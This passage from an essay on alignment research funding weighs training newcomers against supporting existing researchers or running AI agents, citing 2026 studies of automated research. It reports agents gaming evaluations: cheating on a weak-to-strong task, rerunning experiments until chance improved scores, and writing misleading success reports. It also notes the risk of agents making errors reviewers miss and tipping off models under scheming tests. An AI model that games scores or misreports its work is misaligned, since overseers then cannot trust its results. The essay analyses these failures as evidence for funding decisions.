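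Even after adjusting for field and other characteristics, professors at the 90th percentile believed they were roughly 30 times as productive as those at the 10th. In the economists' model, moving funding and duties to the people who could use them best, without moving funding between broad fields, raised total output by 130% to 160%. Moving only the funding raised it by 150%, and moving only the duties by about 1%.

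Bertolotti and colleagues calculate that budgets would have to grow by roughly 40% to achieve the same increase without reallocation. The extra money presumably has most of its effect among people who now have very little, since the median professor had only $5,000 a year in guaranteed funding. This would explain how the two numbers fit together, even though the model has constant returns to scale, so that giving everyone 40% more money and no more time could not raise output by more than 40%.

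The economists call their results plausible upper bounds. The results rely on what people said they would pay in hypothetical choices, and on professors' beliefs about their own productivity. An overconfident professor looks productive in the data, so the model allocates that person more money. Random errors in the answers also make productivity look more unequal than it is, which exaggerates the gain from reallocation.

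It is hard to tell which researchers have too few resources, because rank, age, gender and publication record together explained very little of the mismatch between researchers' actual resources and the model's optimal allocation. Those with more grants and citations tended to have 5% to 10% more than the optimum. Women tended to have about $10,000 a year less. An alignment funder who gives more to the most cited researchers may therefore gain little.

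A 20% improvement in someone three times as productive as the average researcher adds 0.6 of an average researcher's output a year, more than the newcomer in the example ever contributes. The same support for someone half as productive as average adds 0.1. Supporting existing researchers is therefore a much better investment if funders can identify the most productive ones, which they could do by giving several researchers a little help and expanding it where the results are good.

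### Crowding, mentors and new agendas

Crowding by itself doesn't change the break-even time, so it isn't a reason to prefer supporting existing researchers over adding new ones. Suppose half of all results in a popular topic duplicate someone else's. This halves the newcomer's useful output from 0.4 to 0.2, the gain from supporting an existing researcher from 0.2 to 0.1, and the mentor's loss from 0.3 to 0.15, so the two options are still equal at 3.5 years.

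Crowding changes the choice when the two people would work on different topics. If the newcomer joins the crowded topic and the established researcher works on a neglected one, each adds 0.2 a year, so the newcomer never makes up for the output lost to training. If the newcomer starts on a neglected agenda and the established researcher stays in the crowded topic, the break-even time falls to 2.3 years, even if the mentor's lost output was worth the full 0.3.

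Interpretability is far more crowded than agent foundations, so if both topics are worth pursuing, adding another interpretability researcher needs a stronger justification than adding someone to work on theory. Supporting established researchers can also relieve crowding, if the money pays for one of them to change topic or to write a review that saves others reading time.

Mentoring capacity also varies within the field. In a group whose senior members have time to spare, a newcomer may hardly reduce output, which brings the break-even down to two years. Where each mentor already supervises several people, one more could reduce output by 0.6 and raise the break-even to five years. Such a group may have to support its existing researchers first, for example by paying for a research manager so that mentors have time for more juniors.

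Newcomers widen the range of ideas only if someone pays them to. MATS found in its interviews that employers mostly hire people to advance an existing agenda. A grant that lasts several years and doesn't depend on quick results gives a newcomer more freedom to start a new agenda. Without such independent funding, most recruits will work on established agendas, where an assistant or an AI system might do just as well.

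Adding researchers is most promising where there are unexplored agendas, mentors with spare time, independent funding and many years to benefit from their work. The case for supporting existing researchers is strongest in crowded topics with overworked mentors, and when time is short.

### How much time is left

Forecasts of AI progress suggest very different values of T. The forecasting group AI Futures Project published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All its authors think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate that Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

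The table starts at the end of 2026 and assumes that human research stops adding anything at the end of the forecast year.

| Human research stops mattering at the end of | T | Gain from a newcomer | Gain from deepening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 year | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2030 | 4 years | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2040 | 14 years | 4.9 | 2.8 |

In the shortest case, a newcomer who starts training now does harm, because they use up a mentor's time and never contribute. Recruiting newcomers and supporting existing researchers are almost equally good in the middle case, and recruiting is clearly better in the longest one.

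A funder who is unsure of T should weigh the gain or loss in each case by its probability. Recruitment is worse by 0.5 if T is one year and better by 2.1 if T is 14 years. If those were the only possibilities, recruitment would be better on average whenever the probability of 14 years was above about 19%. So even someone who thinks AI will probably replace human researchers in 2027 could have a reason to keep training people.

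Research may be worth more if time is short, because less of it will exist when people need it. If having one year left is as likely as having 14, supporting existing researchers is better when a unit of progress is worth more than about four times as much in the one-year case as in the 14-year case. Supporting existing researchers is also easier to reverse, because a funder can pay for a year of assistance and then reconsider. A funder who stops supporting a newcomer after a year has paid for the training while getting nothing back.

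Hiring people who have already trained can help sooner than training new ones. If someone has finished a fellowship and can contribute 0.4 a year at once, hiring them does more from the first day than supporting existing researchers. If they need another three months and take up 0.1 of a mentor's year, hiring them breaks even after one year. Fellowships probably produce more graduates than the field hires, so a funder who expects little time could still add people by hiring these graduates.

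None of these dates marks an exact end to useful human work. People might still need to choose goals or judge evidence after AI does most research, and they might lose influence earlier if companies stop acting on their advice.

### AI agents on measurable problems

A third option is to spend the money on AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Agents don't need years of training, and a funder can run many of them in parallel, but people still have to choose the problem and check the results. If agents add *a* units of output per year, and directing and checking them reduces people's own output by *c* units per year, the gain over *T* years is (*a* − *c*)·*T*.

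Suppose agents add 0.5 a year (a) and checking their work takes away 0.2 (c). Their net gain is then 0.3 a year, compared with 0.2 from deepening. The agents are ahead of deepening from the start, and the newcomer needs seven years to catch up with them. If checking takes away 0.4 instead, the agents' net gain is only 0.1 a year, half as much as deepening provides. Two trials in 2026 showed that agents can be very productive on alignment problems where results are easy to check.

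Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes the earlier trial. The task was to train a strong model using a much weaker one as its teacher, a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 100% meant that it reached its full potential. Two researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and reached 23%. Nine copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reached 97% after another five days, with 800 hours of agent work at a cost of about $18,000.

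The best method also scored 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, tasks the agents had not worked on. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. The company suggests that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given. Some agents also tried to cheat, including one that skipped the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick the most common answer.

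*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended this approach to ten failures that public tests can measure, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on small models and shared the results. For all ten failures, the leading method also helped on a test the agents had never seen.

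Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods, spending up to eight hours on each. The AI agents beat the best human proposal on all seven failures that the researchers had addressed, after an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 an hour each in model use, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, excluding the computing needed to train the test models. An eight-hour proposal from a researcher, at $150 an hour, costs $1,200.

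Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison gave the agents an advantage. The agents, unlike the people, could revise their methods after seeing the scores. The winning score was also the best of roughly 150, so some of its lead was luck. Still, agents did no better when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction. For problems with a reliable score, current agents may need little guidance from experienced people.

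Another test followed up on April's disappointing result on a production model. An agent created about 2,400 training examples for an early version of one of Anthropic's leading models and raised that version's alignment score to 65% within about 60 hours. The released version, which had gone through the company's full alignment training, scored 72%. The test covered only the same ten failures, so it doesn't show that the two versions were almost equally safe overall.

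MATS's autumn terms provide $39,000 for a three-month fellow. The same amount would pay for about two repeats of the April trial, or for 260 hours of a researcher's time at $150 an hour. The agents are probably the best use of that money when the problem is well defined and has a trustworthy test.

### AI agents on open-ended research

Conceptual progress can seldom be measured with a score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 in model credits for each paper and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' results as if for a leading conference.

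The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions close to the authors' own, so a lack of initial ideas was not the main problem. They abandoned those directions after testing them on small or artificial data sets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the credits unspent. When automated reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research.

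Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the work, and they had their own preferred approaches. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with a different model and software and saw nearly all the same failures.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes another test, by the research group Epoch AI. Two models each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one they had not seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after adjusting for the extra time its method took, and the other achieved no real improvement. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then wrote misleading accounts of their success.

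In the formula, misleading accounts raise c. Owen and Bye had to check every claim, which uses up some of the time that agents save. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by two of the researchers behind the unpublished-paper test, also points out that speeding up some steps a hundredfold achieves little if the others stay the same. If agents do 80% of a project 100 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes only about five times as fast. Like serial time, the remaining 20% limits what any number of parallel workers can achieve.

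These tests used models from mid-2026, and their results may not last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of software tasks AI can complete at a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold during a newcomer's year of training. Completing longer software tasks doesn't necessarily mean having better research judgement, but funders should not base plans for several years ahead on what agents failed to do in these tests.

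### Why mathematics is different

The strongest evidence that AI can produce new ideas comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how well computers can find approximate solutions. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

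These proofs are strong evidence that AI can do more than recombine what people already know. But mathematicians could accept them quickly because a computer checked them. Suppose agents produce 1,000 candidate ideas and one is excellent. If the ideas are formal proofs, a computer can discard the failures, but if they are new framings for alignment and each takes a day to assess, assessing them all would take one expert more than four working years.

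*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) explains why alignment research is often difficult to check. Nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models. Someone must then judge what the results imply about the dangerous system. People may consistently get this wrong, and agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss.

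Agents can also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for. In one example from the paper, an agent gives a file a name that identifies it as a test for scheming. The model being tested might then behave well only because it recognises the test.

Running more AI agents does not necessarily provide more independent evidence. If five independent studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000. If the same model carried out all five and would repeat any mistake in each, the chance is still 10%. Bowkis and colleagues worry that a large body of such research could make a dangerous system look safe.

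AI agents could probably speed up the mathematical parts of alignment theory a great deal. Once a theorist has defined what it means for a system to accept correction, an agent might prove which designs have that property, and a computer could check the proof. But the check would not show whether the definition captured what people need from a real system. If proofs become easier to produce, people who can propose and criticise definitions become more valuable, and funders can find them among both newcomers and established researchers.

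### Whether AI narrows research

Agents might also make researchers more alike. In the April trial, agents that started from the same place quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Giving each agent a vague suggestion, such as to try interpretability tools, was enough to make their ideas diverge. Chen and colleagues found even stronger convergence. When their agents worked on the tendency to agree with users, 98% of the methods used the same basic technique.

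In that trial, wider exploration wasn't associated with better scores, so convergence may do little harm when a reliable test exists. Convergence is more worrying when nobody knows which approach is right. Agents that accepted only unusual methods did much better on a broader behavioural test for power-seeking, but worse on the broader test for agreeing with users.

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, received nearly five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. The researchers also used a language model to map papers by topic, and compared equal-sized samples of papers that did and didn't use AI. Those that used AI covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics,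 and later papers that cited the same work interacted 22% less with one another. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes the results as "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular topic without building on each other's work.

More productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, although AI users' advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers. The narrowing of topics is small, and it doesn't prove that science as a whole covers fewer of them. Someone who publishes three times as many papers across a slightly narrower range could still explore more. Most of the data come from older kinds of machine learning, which need large data sets and so draw people to topics that have them. Today's AI agents could write a theoretical argument without data, so their effect on alignment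 may differ.

AI also affects the original choice, because both established researchers and newcomers can use it. If it multiplies everyone's output equally, the break-even stays at 3.5 years. If it helps newcomers learn twice as fast, the break-even falls to 2.5 years. If it mainly helps people experienced enough to spot an agent's mistakes, d rises faster than y and deepening becomes more attractive. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, argue from an economic model that better AI raises productivity more when a larger share of scientists are expert in using it. Teaching existing alignment researchers to direct agents could therefore be one of the cheaper forms of deepening.

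AI may also reduce the number of positions where newcomers can learn. In Hao and colleagues' data, teams that used AI had 31% fewer junior scientists than other teams, but only 11% fewer established ones. An alignment team that replaces juniors with agents saves mentors' time now, but trains fewer people who could later judge the agents' work. That hardly matters if T is one or two years, but if T is 14 years, a funder should keep paying for some junior positions, even where an agent could run the same experiments for less.
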